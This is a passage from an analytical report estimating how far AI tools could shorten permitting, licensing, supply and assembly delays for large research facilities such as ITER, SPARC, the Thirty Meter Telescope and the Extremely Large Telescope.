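Neither set of figures separates drafting from waiting or consultation. Agencies haven't consistently recorded when they paused a review, so a year in which nobody worked on a statement looks the same as a year of writing. The rules required a 30-day wait between the final statement and the decision, but the median gap was 2.8 months, so the required wait accounts for less than half of it. Lawsuits after the decision add to these totals. Of the major transport and energy projects that completed a full impact statement between 2010 and 2018, 28 percent faced a lawsuit before construction.

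The Center for Progressive Reform, a critic of faster permitting, argues that reviews are rarely the main cause of project delays. If a facility takes 20 years from proposal to first result, a 26-month review is about 11 percent of that time, and it adds less than 26 months to the schedule if engineers keep designing during the review.

### What AI drafting saves

In *DraftNEPABench*, Acharya, Lakha and colleagues tested how well AI could write parts of an impact statement. Nineteen specialists who had written such documents turned sections from 22 published statements into 102 tasks. Each task came with detailed instructions and about six reference documents, and the published section, which averaged about 1,270 words, served as the model answer. The team gave the tasks to three coding agents, which are built to write software but can also search files and revise their own text. The agents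 ran on 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The agents took between 8 and 14 minutes per draft on average. AI judges scored the drafts from 1 to 5, where 3 meant partly correct and 4 mostly correct. Claude Code, the best of the three agents, averaged 3.75 and scored lowest on accuracy, at 3.47. Specialists gave it 4.10 on a sample of 25 tasks, but they saw only the draft that the AI judges had rated highest out of five attempts. The scores do not fully reflect whether a section would stand up in court.

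In a test by OpenAI and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (OpenAI, 2026), 19 experts judged that coding agents could save 1 to 5 hours per subsection, or up to about 15 percent of drafting time. If five hours is 15 percent, a subsection takes about 33 hours to write without an agent and about 28 with one, even though the agent finishes its draft within minutes. People presumably spend much of the remaining time checking facts, analysing data and rewriting. Newer models would probably save more time because they make fewer mistakes for people to find.

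Pacific Northwest National Laboratory gives much larger figures for PermitAI, its set of AI tools for federal reviewers. The laboratory's *PermitAI* reports efficiency gains of up to 50 percent for specialists. In a summary of feedback from over 700 testers, it lists a gain of about 50 percent for the tools that search more than 140,000 past review documents. Another tool, which sorts public comments by topic, cut the time for that task by 94 percent. The laboratory repeats the 15 percent figure for drafting.

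These percentages refer to different tasks, so they do not conflict. Suppose a specialist spends 100 hours on a review: 20 searching old documents, 60 drafting, 10 sorting comments and 10 in meetings. The tools would save 10 hours of searching, 9 of drafting and a little over 9 of sorting, or about 28 percent of the total. The drafting figure is the saving experts expected after a controlled test, while the search figure comes from a trial without a published comparison group.

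### From hours saved to months saved

Saving an agency hours of work may not make it publish its statement any sooner. If drafting fills a third of the 26-month median review and lies entirely on the critical path, saving 15 percent of the drafting time would shorten the review by 1.3 months, or 5 percent, and saving 50 percent would shorten it by 4.3 months. Even if drafting took no time, the review would still last more than 17 months. Nobody has measured drafting's actual share, which surely varies by project.

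Even these savings assume the agency isn't waiting for anything else. If biologists must watch a site through a full nesting season, writing the other chapters faster doesn't help. If surveys and drafting take 18 months, six of them for drafting, and consultation with local groups takes 20 months over the same period, the review would still take 20 months even if AI halved the drafting time.

The National Science Foundation's (NSF's) review of the Thirty Meter Telescope went much the same way, according to the updates in its *Thirty Meter Telescope*. NSF published its notice in July 2022 and took comments for 60 days. It received thousands, and in January 2023 it said it needed more time to read them. AI could have shortened this delay. The PermitAI sorting tool handles more than 2,500 comments an hour, so staff could have started considering the substance of the comments within a day or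 two.

NSF learned from the comments that it had to change how it consulted Native Hawaiians, and it set out to invite more than 150 organisations and individuals. It planned the first meetings for early 2024, then postponed them to make the process more inclusive. In July 2024 it extended the review to the end of 2026. In May 2025 it postponed the consultation meetings again to fit them in with other work at the agency. Sorting the comments faster would have brought NSF to the consultation sooner, but the later delays came from its own decisions about how and when to meet people.

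OpenAI expects the average approval time for federally reviewed projects to fall "from months to weeks". That is plausible for the short reviews, which are the great majority. Agencies could not finish a full environmental impact statement in weeks as long as the public has a month or two to comment on it.

### Licences for reactors and fusion machines

Nuclear machines also need a safety licence. The combined licence to build and operate took 46 months at Vogtle. Recent reviews by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission have been faster, but they cover only construction permits, so each reactor still needs an operating licence. Kairos Power applied in September 2021 to build Hermes, a test reactor in Tennessee, and received its permit 26 months later, in December 2023. The permit for Hermes 2, a plant based on the same design, took 16 months. The commission's staff finished their safety review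 of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming in December 2025, about 21 months after the application and eight months ahead of the original plan. In May 2025 the president ordered the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months.

The improvement began before AI drafting tools were common. The Hermes 2 review was quick largely because the staff had just examined its predecessor, and builders gain the same advantage from repeating a design. AI tools are now becoming available to both applicants and regulators. Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft announced in 2025 that they were developing software to assemble the engineering and safety reports in an application for people to check. Atomic Canyon built a search tool for the commission's public archive of about 50 million pages, and the Diablo Canyon plant in California was the first to install it. The developers of PermitAI have tried their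 comment-sorting tool on cases from the commission.

In much of a reactor licensing review, the staff find a gap in the application, the applicant does more analysis, and the staff read the reply. Software that found such gaps before filing could remove whole rounds of this, saving both sides months. The commission would still have to satisfy itself that the reactor was safe, and a new type of fuel might need tests that take years.

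Regulators can make a machine much easier to license by changing its category, as the United States has done with fusion. A fission reactor contains enough fuel for a chain reaction that must be kept under control, whereas a fusion plasma cools and the reaction stops when something goes wrong. In April 2023 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided to regulate fusion machines under its rules for radioactive materials, which also cover particle accelerators. Fusion machines still contain radioactive tritium and make their own steel radioactive, but the commissioners accepted that the lighter rules could deal with both. Congress defined fusion machines separately in law in 2024. Most states can issue materials licences themselves, so Massachusetts oversees the SPARC fusion machine. ITER, by contrast, is a nuclear installation under French law, and the French regulator held up its assembly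 in 2022.

### Changes in the law

Congress has also tried to speed up environmental reviews directly. In 2023 it set a deadline of two years for an impact statement and one year for an assessment, and it limited the length of both documents. Agencies must tell Congress each year which deadlines they missed, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Report to Congress on Missed Deadlines*. An agency can extend a deadline, as NSF did for the Thirty Meter Telescope.

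The median fell by 17 months between 2019 and 2024, almost entirely without AI. That is 13 times the 1.3-month saving worked out above. How much of the fall the law caused is uncertain. Many statements finished in 2024 had begun before the deadline existed, and the Council on Environmental Quality said it would take several more years to see the full effect.

An agency can also split the review, studying a whole programme once and then writing a shorter review for each site. Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA insights* (2026) found that these follow-up reviews were faster than full statements, though it did not count the time spent on the programme review. A split review might suit a laboratory that upgrades the same site every few years, but it would do little for a single telescope on a new mountain.

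In 2025 the Council withdrew its government-wide NEPA regulations, which had set the minimum comment periods, and left each agency to follow its own procedures. National Law Review's *CEQ Formally Repeals NEPA Regulations Leading to a New Look for NEPA* (2026) dates the final rule to January 2026. The effects of the repeal will take years to appear.

The courts also changed the law. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The federal Surface Transportation Board took about 26 months to produce an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages and approved the line in December 2021. Eagle County, Colorado, and environmental groups sued. In 2023 an appeals court threw out the approval because the board had not fully studied the drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. In May 2025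 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent. It held that judges must give agencies substantial deference over what to study, and that the board did not have to examine the effects of separate projects.

The lawsuit had by then lasted about 41 months, much longer than the review. AI might have sped up the writing of the review's 3,600 pages. The ruling lets agencies write fewer pages and makes opponents less likely to win over what an agency left out. Research facilities may benefit less, since a telescope or collider has few indirect effects of that kind. An agency may also now miss a harm that a court would once have made it study.

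### More filings, mistakes and lawsuits

Critics worry that faster drafting will lead to worse documents and more lawsuits. R Street Institute (2021) reported that agencies with short reviews, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely as others to face a lawsuit, and that longer preparation was associated with more wins in court. But these are only correlations, and the Forest Service may attract lawsuits because people care about forests, regardless of how long its reviews take.

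The Northern Alaska Environmental Center points out that PermitAI, which relies on old documents, does not track whether a past review lost in court or used outdated information, so an agency could repeat old mistakes faster. The center also fears that software will oversimplify consultation with tribes. OpenAI acknowledges that models may not point out that their sources are incomplete or out of date unless someone tells them to.

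The agencies reply that people still make the decisions. The federal Permitting Council is spending about $14 million on AI tools at three agencies. Its director, Emily Domenech, told Bloomberg Government (*White House Deploys AI to Speed Environmental Permitting*, 2026) that she does not fear more lawsuits, because the tools replace chores such as copying data between spreadsheets and leave the expert's review in place. She added that copying by hand introduces errors. The Army Corps of Engineers expects its tool to save 42,000 hours a year, about the work of 21 people.

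The reply is convincing for digital forms and spreadsheets but weaker for drafting, where a tired reviewer may approve a fluent paragraph with a wrong figure in it. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) acknowledges that the systems still need human oversight. That oversight depends on agencies giving their experts time to check the drafts, which is part of the time the agencies hope to save.

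Cheaper applications could also lengthen the queue. In the simplest model of a queue, if an office can decide μ cases a year and λ new ones arrive, the average case takes

*T* = 1 / (μ − λ)

years from filing to decision. An office that can decide 10 cases a year and receives 8 takes six months per case. If AI helps applicants to file 9.5 a year, the average rises to two years. The office would have to work 15 percent faster, deciding 11.5 cases a year, to get back to six months. Giving AI to applicants but not to regulators could therefore make everyone wait longer.

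Lawsuits could also cancel the 1.3 months saved in drafting. If a suit delays a project by two years, a rise of about five percentage points in the chance of a suit would be enough. Software that found the weak points in a statement before an opponent's lawyer did would lower that chance, and a five-point drop would save about as much time as the faster drafting.

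## Scarce materials, components and suppliers

A project that has its money, site and licence still has to buy its parts, and manufacturers may never have made enough of them. Many large research facilities depend on a material with few other uses, and need more of it than the world's factories produce in a year. These orders can't be filled on time until somebody builds more factories, and factory owners have good reasons to hesitate before expanding.

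### Wire for ITER

ITER's strongest magnets contain niobium-tin, a compound that can carry current without resistance in higher magnetic fields than the niobium-titanium in hospital scanners. Because niobium-tin is brittle, manufacturers first draw a billet, a thick rod of niobium, copper and tin, into wire less than a millimetre thick. They heat the wire to form the compound only after it has its final shape.

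Before ITER, the world made at most 15 tonnes of niobium-tin wire a year, according to Dulon's *Toroidal field coils* (2013). *How niobium-tin came out of the niche*, published by ITER, reports that ITER's two niobium-tin magnet systems need more than 600 tonnes, or 40 years of output at the old rate.

The larger system, the toroidal field coils, needed 384 tonnes of wire. It came from eight suppliers in six countries or regions, three of them new to the market. Vostner, Jewell and Pong (2017), in *Statistical analysis of the Nb3Sn strand production*, report that the eight made more than 500 tonnes between 2008 and 2015. At the peak they produced 15 tonnes a month, as much as the world had once made in a year. The extra wire covered samples, spares and losses in cabling, which ranged from 8 to 25 percent.

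The wire arrived on the schedule the project had set when it expected to start ITER in 2019, but crews are still assembling the machine more than a decade after the peak. Governments removed a serious supply limit with several years' notice and, by Dulon's account, more than €200 million.

### Building a factory for one customer

A supplier has to recover the cost of a new plant from the orders it expects. A project can get its material sooner by paying for a larger plant, but this raises the price per kilogram if no other customer follows. Suppose a plant costs $1 million per tonne of annual capacity, and a project wants 500 tonnes. A plant that makes 100 tonnes a year costs $100 million, fills the order in five years and adds $200 to the cost of each kilogram. To fill the order in two years, the supplier needs a plant that makes 250 tonnes a year, which adds $500 per kilogram and then stands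 idle.

The supplier also risks losing the order. A firm that had built a plant for the Superconducting Super Collider's magnets would have lost its customer when Congress cancelled the project. Long contracts reduce that risk but add the risk that exchange rates and metal prices will change. Vostner and colleagues estimate that this second risk added 10 to 15 percent to fixed-price contracts longer than three years. Buying in successive lots of more than 10 tonnes, with each price published before the next tender, cut prices by 30 to 40 percent overall.

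Events after ITER justified some of the caution. JASTEC, a Japanese supplier, had invested heavily, and ITER contracts once made up half its production. When the big orders ended, the industry consolidated. According to Cooley, Larbalestier and Amm in *Challenges and Opportunities to Assure Future Manufacturing of Magnet Conductors*, CERN's upgrade of the LHC then needed about 25 tonnes of a higher grade of niobium-tin, which only one firm could make to the required standard. They estimated that demand for that grade outside big projects was about one tonne a year, and warned that American production might shut down.

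Leftover wire is little help, because the grades are not interchangeable. Fusion for Energy's *Technical Note in Support of the Sale of Surpluss Nb3Sn Conductor Strand* (2024) lists about five tonnes from ITER for sale. That is several years of demand by weight, but accelerator magnets need wire with different properties.

Cooley and colleagues recommend that laboratories buy about a tonne a year and keep a small stockpile, so that the factory and its staff stay in practice. *Magnets Technology Mapping* (2026), which Fusion for Energy, the European Union's fusion agency, prepared with CERN and the research consortium EUROfusion, calls the stop-start pattern of public projects an "existential threat" to established manufacturers.

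The proton stage of CERN's Future Circular Collider would need 10,000 tonnes of accelerator-grade wire by 2050, according to Cooley (2023). ITER's suppliers, working at their peak rate, would need about 55 years to make that much. The proton stage is decades away, so there is time to build factories if somebody commits the money early enough.

### Tape for compact tokamaks

SPARC and similar machines use a newer superconductor, a metal tape coated with a film a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, made of a rare-earth element, barium, copper and oxygen. In the leading process, a laser vaporises a block of the compound and the vapour settles on the moving tape. Conditions in the chamber must stay within narrow limits, sometimes for more than ten hours.

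A powerful research magnet at the US National High Magnetic Field Laboratory took 11 kilometres of REBCO superconducting tape. The SPARC fusion device takes roughly 10,000 kilometres of tape 4 millimetres wide, according to Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Commercial compact fusion triggered REBCO tape industry*. They count about 15 makers, which together can produce just over 5,000 kilometres a year of tape 12 millimetres wide. Each kilometre of the wide tape makes three kilometres of the narrow tape, so SPARC alone would use about two thirds of a year's world capacity. Britain's planned STEP fusion plant needs tens of thousands of kilometres, according to Tokamak Energy's *The Quality Control Landscape for HTS Tape* (2026).

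In a 2024 presentation, Molodyk, of the superconducting tape maker Faraday Factory Japan, put potential demand at more than three times the company's capacity and told customers to order soon or expect to wait. The company would build dedicated factories, but only for "large sustainable volume". Expansion also depended on its suppliers, since the process needs powerful lasers. eeNews Europe's *Coherent and Faraday 1867 to scale up production of superconducting tape* describes a letter of intent between the company's parent and the laser maker Coherent.

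Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced in September its largest single tape order, with Fujikura of Japan, for its ARC power plants. In October Shanghai Superconductor finished the shell of a plant designed to make 15,000 kilometres of wide tape a year (Yicai Global, *Shanghai Finishes Second-Gen, High-Temperature Superconducting Tape Base Building*, 2026). That would be three times the world capacity Zhao and colleagues counted a year earlier, and enough for four or five SPARCs a year. The plant is due to produce its first tape in early 2027.

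Europe is further behind. *Proxima announces plan for German HTS production facility* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the stellarator company Proxima Fusion and the state of Lower Saxony have agreed to look at sites, funding and permits. *Proxima Fusion and Fujikura Join Forces to Advance Industrial-Scale HTS Manufacturing* (Dantz, 2026) describes a memorandum that Proxima signed with Fujikura the next month. Proxima brings the long-term demand a tape maker wants to see before it builds, but so far the two companies have agreed only to evaluate a plant.

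Tape makers may find customers that ITER's wire suppliers never had, because power cables use the same tape and fusion companies plan to build many machines. If those plans fail, the new factories could sit idle, as some wire production lines did after supplying ITER.

### Mirror segments for the Extremely Large Telescope

The European Southern Observatory (ESO) is building the Extremely Large Telescope in Chile, with a main mirror 39 metres across. No one can cast a single mirror that large, so 798 hexagonal segments will work together as one. The mirror has six identical sectors, each with 133 segments of different shapes. ESO ordered a seventh set as spares, for a total of 931 segments.

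The German company Schott won the glass contract in 2017 and delivered its first 18 blanks in May 2019, according to *ESO's Extremely Large Telescope Optics Update*. It had finished more than 800 by the end of 2023 and expected to complete the rest by June 2024. Safran Reosc in France glues 39 pads to each blank, then shapes, polishes and cuts it, and uses an ion beam to remove the last errors to nanometre accuracy, according to an SPIE conference paper.

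Safran Reosc also won its contract in 2017, but it had to design a plant for the job and began steady production only in spring 2022. *Manufacturing ELT M1 segments* (2024) credits automation with raising output to one mirror a day. ESO's *ELT M1 segments take shape at Safran Reosc polishing facilities* (2023) gives a peak target of five a week. At that rate, polishing 931 segments takes about three and a half years. In 2025 ESO was planning for first light, the telescope's first observation of the sky, in March 2029. The last glass blank was due almost five years before that, so the supply of blanks is unlikely to delay the telescope.

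### What data centres can buy

Research agencies can rarely pay extra for speed. Companies building AI data centres spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year and are in a hurry, so their experience is a useful test of how much extra spending helps. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reports that the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook of November 2026 found that slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment were limiting these companies' growth.

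Power equipment was already scarce. In mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average American wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks, about two and a half years, and waits for some large gas turbines reached seven years. Colliders and fusion devices need large transformers too, and the laboratories that build them join the same queue with far less to spend than other buyers.

Manufacturers are adding capacity, but only as fast as they can build factories. Ibiden, which makes the boards that AI chips sit on, plans to spend $12.5 billion on four new buildings in Japan, but only after 2030, according to Voltgrid News' *Ibiden Plans $12.5B for Four AI Chip Substrate Buildings in Gifu* (2026). Hsiao (2026), in *Furukawa Electric to invest JPY100 billion to double rollable ribbon cable capacity*, reports a smaller expansion, worth about $630 million, in optical cable for data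 centres. Furukawa also owns the superconducting tape maker SuperPower. A company with both products may well build its next factory to supply data centres, because their demand looks surer than that of a one-off research machine.

### Results from AI in materials and manufacturing

AI can help in a shortage without adding a factory, for example by finding a substitute material or reducing waste. Most results so far come from laboratories. The Department of Energy describes a project at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in which AI agents plan experiments on separating metals and use the results to choose the next test. The project has recovered samarium and other rare earths from magnets, and magnesium from the salty water that oil wells bring up. The department says the method can cut the search for a good process from "months or years to days".

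A good process still needs a plant to run it at scale. The Department of Energy calls the gap between discovery and commercial production the biggest challenge in industrial manufacturing. To develop superconducting wire, researchers begin with small samples, move to wires from billets of up to about two kilograms, and then ask a factory to try billets of 10 to 45 kilograms. Before the LHC upgrade, laboratories bought 100 to 1,000 kilograms a year for a decade to prove that the wire was consistent. Cooley and colleagues estimate that the whole cycle takes about ten years.

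Iron-based superconductors are a possible substitute at an early stage of development. They need no rare earths, and manufacturers could probably make them by packing powder into tubes. Chinese researchers have made 100-metre lengths, but the wires carry too little current for most magnets. AI could speed up the search for a better recipe and might reduce the number of trial billets needed, but someone would still have to make kilometres of the wire and wind it into test coils.

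The ITER order gives a rough idea of how much time could be saved by wasting less wire. At the old rate of 15 tonnes a year, making 500 tonnes would have taken 33 years. With no waste and no spares, only 384 tonnes would have been needed, which would have taken 26 years. New and enlarged factories made the 500 tonnes in seven years.

Software could also catch faults sooner. At one ITER supplier, a problem in an early production step began to appear around the 450th billet. Because six to eight months can pass between assembling a billet and testing the finished wire at low temperature, a later group of billets had gone outside the control limits before the supplier could correct the problem. An AI system monitoring the factory's sensor data might have detected it earlier, though the system would have needed enough examples of past faults to recognise a new one.

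Tape makers have a similar problem. They usually measure how much current a tape carries at 77 kelvin with no magnetic field, but a fusion magnet runs at about 20 kelvin in more than 10 tesla. Equipment for testing in high fields commonly costs well over $1 million. Cooley and colleagues explain that the usual way of converting one result to the other can fail when microscopic defects in the film vary, and Tokamak Energy found that its test data went out of date as suppliers changed their recipes. Both problems could make it harder for machine learning to predict high-field performance from the 77-kelvin test. There is also no reliable test of how easily a tape's layers peel apart, so a model would have no good measurements of this to learn from. Zhao and colleagues suggest, but do not demonstrate, that mining production data with AI could make tape more consistent.

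Searching for suppliers helps most when many firms make a part. A buyer of transformers or valves might find a factory with a free production slot. But only one firm was qualified to make the wire for the LHC upgrade, and the buyers already knew about it.

### What an AI-run factory would need

The time needed to add capacity depends heavily on whether the maker already knows the process. The tape plant's dates in the table come from Jin Yezi's longer Chinese-language report for Yicai (2026).

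| Product and maker | Start | First output | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niobium-tin wire, JASTEC | Contract, 2008 | First 50 kg, 2009 | About 1 year |
| Telescope glass, Schott | Contract, 2017 | May 2019 | About 1.5 to 2 years |
| Superconducting tape, Shanghai Superconductor | Construction, June 2025 | Due early 2027 | Under 2 years |
| Polished mirror segments, Safran Reosc | Contract, 2017 | Steady output, spring 2022 | About 5 years |

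The first three makers extended a process they already ran, and most of the time probably went into getting the building, furnaces and lasers ready. Safran Reosc had to develop a production line for shapes that nobody had made in such numbers. AI might shorten that kind of development by simulating the line and tuning each machine.

Putting AI in charge of today's factories would not remove the supply limit altogether. It could keep plants running longer and reduce waste, but output would still be limited by the installed equipment, such as the benches used to draw wire. To add capacity quickly, AI would need robots to put up buildings and install equipment, enough factories making the lasers, furnaces and drawing benches, and the raw materials. The Department of Energy describes mineral development as taking years. Robot production is growing quickly, but robots must first learn skills that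 human workers build up over years. For example, one ITER supplier steadily raised its yield because its staff got better at preparing the ends of the wire for drawing.

Testing would slow the first deliveries too. ITER's engineers needed about three months to prepare and test each sample of finished cable at a facility in Switzerland. Testing all of the roughly 140 lengths one at a time would have taken about 35 years, so they tested about a quarter of the production lengths and used statistics from the wire to judge the rest. Better models might justify fewer tests, but a new factory has no record to base the statistics on.

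AI could do more by making factories flexible. If one plant could make superconducting wire for three years and something else afterwards, its owner would no longer need a single customer to pay for the whole building. Such a plant would have to maintain quality through each change, which is hard with niobium-tin. At one ITER supplier, wire breakages rose sharply for about 200 billets after the company rearranged the factory floor, although the process itself had not changed.

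## Building and assembling a one-off machine

ITER's suppliers finished the last of its superconducting magnets in 2025. The final section of its steel vessel had reached the site in southern France by October 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). By then crews had spent about three years repairing faults in parts that suppliers had already made. ITER's managers have described these faults in detail, so the project shows unusually clearly what slows assembly and how much of the delay AI might have prevented.

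### What ITER is and who makes it

ITER is a tokamak meant to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, for at least 400 seconds at a time. It will test, at the scale of a power plant, a plasma that gets most of its heat from its own fusion reactions, but it will not generate electricity. The plasma will fill a ring-shaped steel vacuum vessel 19 metres across. Magnets cooled to about 4 degrees above absolute zero surround the vessel, and a thermal shield of cooled panels between them keeps the vessel's heat away from the magnets.

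The European Union bears five elevenths of ITER's construction cost, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States bear one eleventh each. They contribute mostly parts rather than money, and these parts make up about 90 percent of the machine, according to *Status of ITER* (Abreu and Pitts, 2026). Europe and Japan made the largest magnets and the United States made the central one. South Korea made four of the vessel's nine sectors and Europe made five. Each member's own agency places the contracts, so ITER's director cannot simply instruct a factory to change its methods.

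The ring is made of nine sectors, each covering 40 degrees and weighing 440 tonnes. In an assembly hall, crews surround each sector with thermal shield panels and two magnets to form a module of about 1,100 tonnes. Cranes then lower the module into a concrete pit.

Construction of ITER began in 2010 with first plasma due in 2018, and in 2016 the members moved that date to 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). The project proposed its current plan in June 2024. ITER (2024) compared the two most recent plans as follows.

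| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025 | 2034 |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Deuterium-tritium fuel | 2035 | 2039 |

ITER needs deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, as fuel to reach its power target. The last two rows show a delay of three or four years, and the first shows nine. The nine-year figure exaggerates the delay because the 2025 milestone was only a brief test at less than 1 percent of the full plasma current, while in 2034 the machine should be complete enough for 27 months of research.

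Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's director-general, put the extra cost of the 2024 plan at about €5 billion. The European Court of Auditors later warned that Europe's contribution alone had risen by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion (Feore, 2026, *Brussels bets on fusion power*). If every member's costs rose in proportion, the total increase would be about €9 billion, but the two estimates may not cover the same years or the same work.

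Several problems delayed ITER at once. Nobody can test whether better prediction, inspection or coordination would have prevented any of them, so the answers offered for each are judgements.

### Edges machined too early

Factories build each vessel sector by welding several large segments together, with about 1.5 kilometres of welds per sector. The sector's outer edges, called bevels, need a precise shape because crews will later weld them to the neighbouring sectors. According to Barabaschi (2025) in *The ITER Project*, the bevels were wrong mainly because suppliers machined the segments to their final shape before welding them together. Weld metal shrinks as it cools and pulls on the surrounding steel, so the finished edges moved.

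Crews lowered the first module into the pit in May 2022. Engineers then concluded that such uneven edges would be too difficult to weld in place and had to be repaired first. Workers filled the low areas of each bevel with weld metal, cut it back with portable milling machines bolted to the sector, and checked the result with ultrasound and X-rays. On sector 8, the worst of the early deliveries, building up the metal took close to three months before machining could begin, according to ITER's *From high-tech robot to standard scratch pads*. At least seven of the nine sectors needed repair, a far higher share than the 30 percent used earlier to illustrate the rework formula.

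Better prediction would probably have prevented this fault. Engineers have long known that welding distorts steel, and a simulation of the welding sequence, or a reviewer who asked why the final machining came before the welding, could have identified the problem before any factory cut metal. Acting on the warning would have cost money, though, because few machine tools can handle a 440-tonne sector, and the repair teams had to develop portable ones. An AI adviser would have had to persuade two members' agencies and their contractors to pay for such tools before anyone had seen a defective edge.

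Inspection would have helped less, and only at a later stage. A careful survey of the first finished sector could not have saved it, but might have changed how factories made the rest.

In ITER's *AI shows promise in unique European trial*, the European agency's team reports that AI did well at predicting weld defects during work on vessel sector 5. This helps find flaws within a weld, but the fault that stopped assembly was in the shape of the whole sector. ITER's *Robots at work* describes a more direct remedy, in which a Spanish subcontractor used several welding robots on one segment and found that they saved time and caused fewer distortions.

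### Cracked cooling pipes

In 2022 the ITER project identified leaks in the thermal shield's cooling pipes. Barabaschi reports in *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development* that inspectors had found three leaks in one part of the shield when they checked it on delivery. The cause was stress corrosion, in which traces of chloride attack stainless steel under tension and tiny cracks spread through it. Abreu and Pitts say the fault would have made the fully assembled tokamak inoperable.

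Repairers could not cut out the cracks one by one, so they replaced all the pipes on the affected panels. ITER's *A summer of substantial progress* (2026) reports that contractors removed about 11 kilometres of pipe and ground away a tonne of silver coating that could have held more chlorine. They welded on pipes of a more resistant steel and polished the panels to a mirror finish to replace the silver. The project also had the shields for two sectors remade as a precaution. The Indian company INOX-CVA finished the work in July 2026, ahead of schedule but three years after it began.

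The thermal shield of the cryostat, the large vacuum chamber that encloses the machine, has the same problem. Some of the shield's panels were already trapped behind other equipment, so crews are abandoning the old pipes there and adding new ones.

Chloride damage to stainless steel is a well-known hazard. Software that compared each manufacturing step with known corrosion risks might well have flagged it, as might a metallurgist with time to read the same documents. Either would have needed an accurate record of the chemicals the factory used and how it cleaned the metal afterwards. Without that record, someone would have had to test samples of the finished panels. Prevention therefore seems plausible, but less likely than for the bevels. Inspection worked to some extent, since it caught the leaks before crews had closed the ring.

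### The regulator's halt

French nuclear safety law lets the regulator set hold points, stages that a project cannot pass without the regulator's consent. ITER was halted at one in 2021, according to Barabaschi's slides, and the regulator formally refused consent in January 2022. The distorted bevels were one reason. The regulator also wanted more evidence on radiation protection and on the structure that carries the tokamak's weight. ITER has since submitted a dossier on those two subjects and planned to submit another on the vessel in 2026. The regulator can authorise welding of the sectors only after ITER has filed both.

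AI might have shortened this delay by finding the gaps in ITER's safety case before the regulator did, and by speeding up the calculations that filled them. But approving the original plan sooner could have done great harm. If the regulator had let welding start in early 2022, crews might have joined misshapen sectors and sealed leaking pipes behind them. The regulatory delay gave engineers time to find a fault they did not yet fully understand.

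Relations have improved since Barabaschi reorganised the project, and ITER and the regulator are now adapting the rules to a tokamak. ITER (2026) announced that the regulator agreed in April 2026 to exclude the vessel from French and European rules on pressure equipment. Magnetic forces, not the pressure of the cooling water, determine how strong the vessel has to be. ITER also proposes to prove its safety in stages, each drawing on experience from the one before, because some facts about dust and trapped tritium will be known only once the machine runs.

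### The pandemic and an unrealistic date

The Covid-19 pandemic closed factories, reduced workforces, held up shipping and made it harder for inspectors to visit suppliers. Better coordination could have rearranged deliveries and moved some inspections online, but it could not have reopened factories that governments had shut.

ITER also blames its own planning, which it calls too optimistic for some of the manufacturing and assembly work. By October 2020, before the regulator's halt and the discovery of the leaks, it had acknowledged that it could not produce a first plasma in 2025. Barabaschi has said that the project would have missed the 2025 date even without the defects.

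The delivery dates support him. The last vessel sector arrived around the start of October 2026, and a module recently took about six and a half months to assemble and install. At that pace, the final module would be installed in April 2027, in the same quarter that ITER expects, so slow manufacturing alone would have delayed the ring about as long as the repairs did. The two causes are not fully separate, however, because some European sectors needed bevel repairs at the factory, and suppliers have less reason to hurry when the assembly site has stopped.

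A realistic forecast in 2016 might have led to a better plan, though the sectors would not have arrived any sooner. The project intended to run its 2025 test without parts that would not be ready, then reopen the machine to install them. If planners had accepted a date in the 2030s, they could have chosen the more complete first machine eight years earlier than they did.

### Why the pace recovered

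Assembly is now ahead of the 2024 plan. Crews lowered the first module into the pit for the second time on 10 April 2025, and they lowered the seventh on 25 and 26 November 2026. Luo (2026) reports in *全球最大“人造太阳”建造又有新进展* that the seventh was the first that had to fit between two modules already in place, with about five centimetres to spare on each side. According to Guancha's *全球最大“人造太阳”建造有了新进展* (2026), assembly is six months ahead, and the last two modules should be in place by the second quarter of 2027.

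Assembling and installing one module took 18 months in 2021. After the repairs, the first module took 7.5 months and the second took 6.5. The hall has two assembly frames, so two crews each taking 6.5 months per module should finish one about every 3.25 months. The seven modules went in at almost exactly that average rate. At the 2021 pace of 18 months per module, the six modules after the first would have taken four and a half years instead of 19 and a half months.

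Most of the improvement came while assembly was stopped. Teams used the time to recheck their instructions and apply lessons from the first attempt. Managers renegotiated the assembly contracts in 2023 and made the organisation less hierarchical. In 2024 ITER ordered a second tool for turning the magnets upright, so crews could prepare two at once. These changes reduced the time for skilled physical work mainly through better planning, which AI could in principle do too. Some of the 18 months may also have been due to doing the work for the first time, and would have shrunk anyway.

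The project also measures its progress more closely. ITER's *Millions of data points, one successful lift* (2026) describes a monthly review of 21 indicators, two of which come from a standard method called earned value management:

schedule index = value of work completed / value of work planned

cost index = value of work completed / actual cost

A schedule index above 1 means that crews have done more work than the plan called for by that date. ITER's index has stayed above 1 since January 2024, and by June 2026 the project had reached 192 major milestones against 188 planned. But the index compares progress with a plan whose dates had just moved back by years, so part of the improvement comes from a more realistic schedule. It also counts work off the critical path, the sequence of tasks that determines the finish date. Assembling the modules is on that path, so the six months gained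 there matter more than the milestone count.

ITER does not credit AI in its own accounts of the recovery. The main AI tool it uses is Lucy, an assistant that finds engineering records and technical notes in seconds. Lucy probably saves staff time, but ITER has published no estimate of its effect on the schedule. At a workshop in April 2026, Simon McIntosh of ITER said that AI can be used now to help with construction and that this could "possibly accelerate the construction schedule" (ITER, 2026). Another speaker described using laser scans to track building progress.

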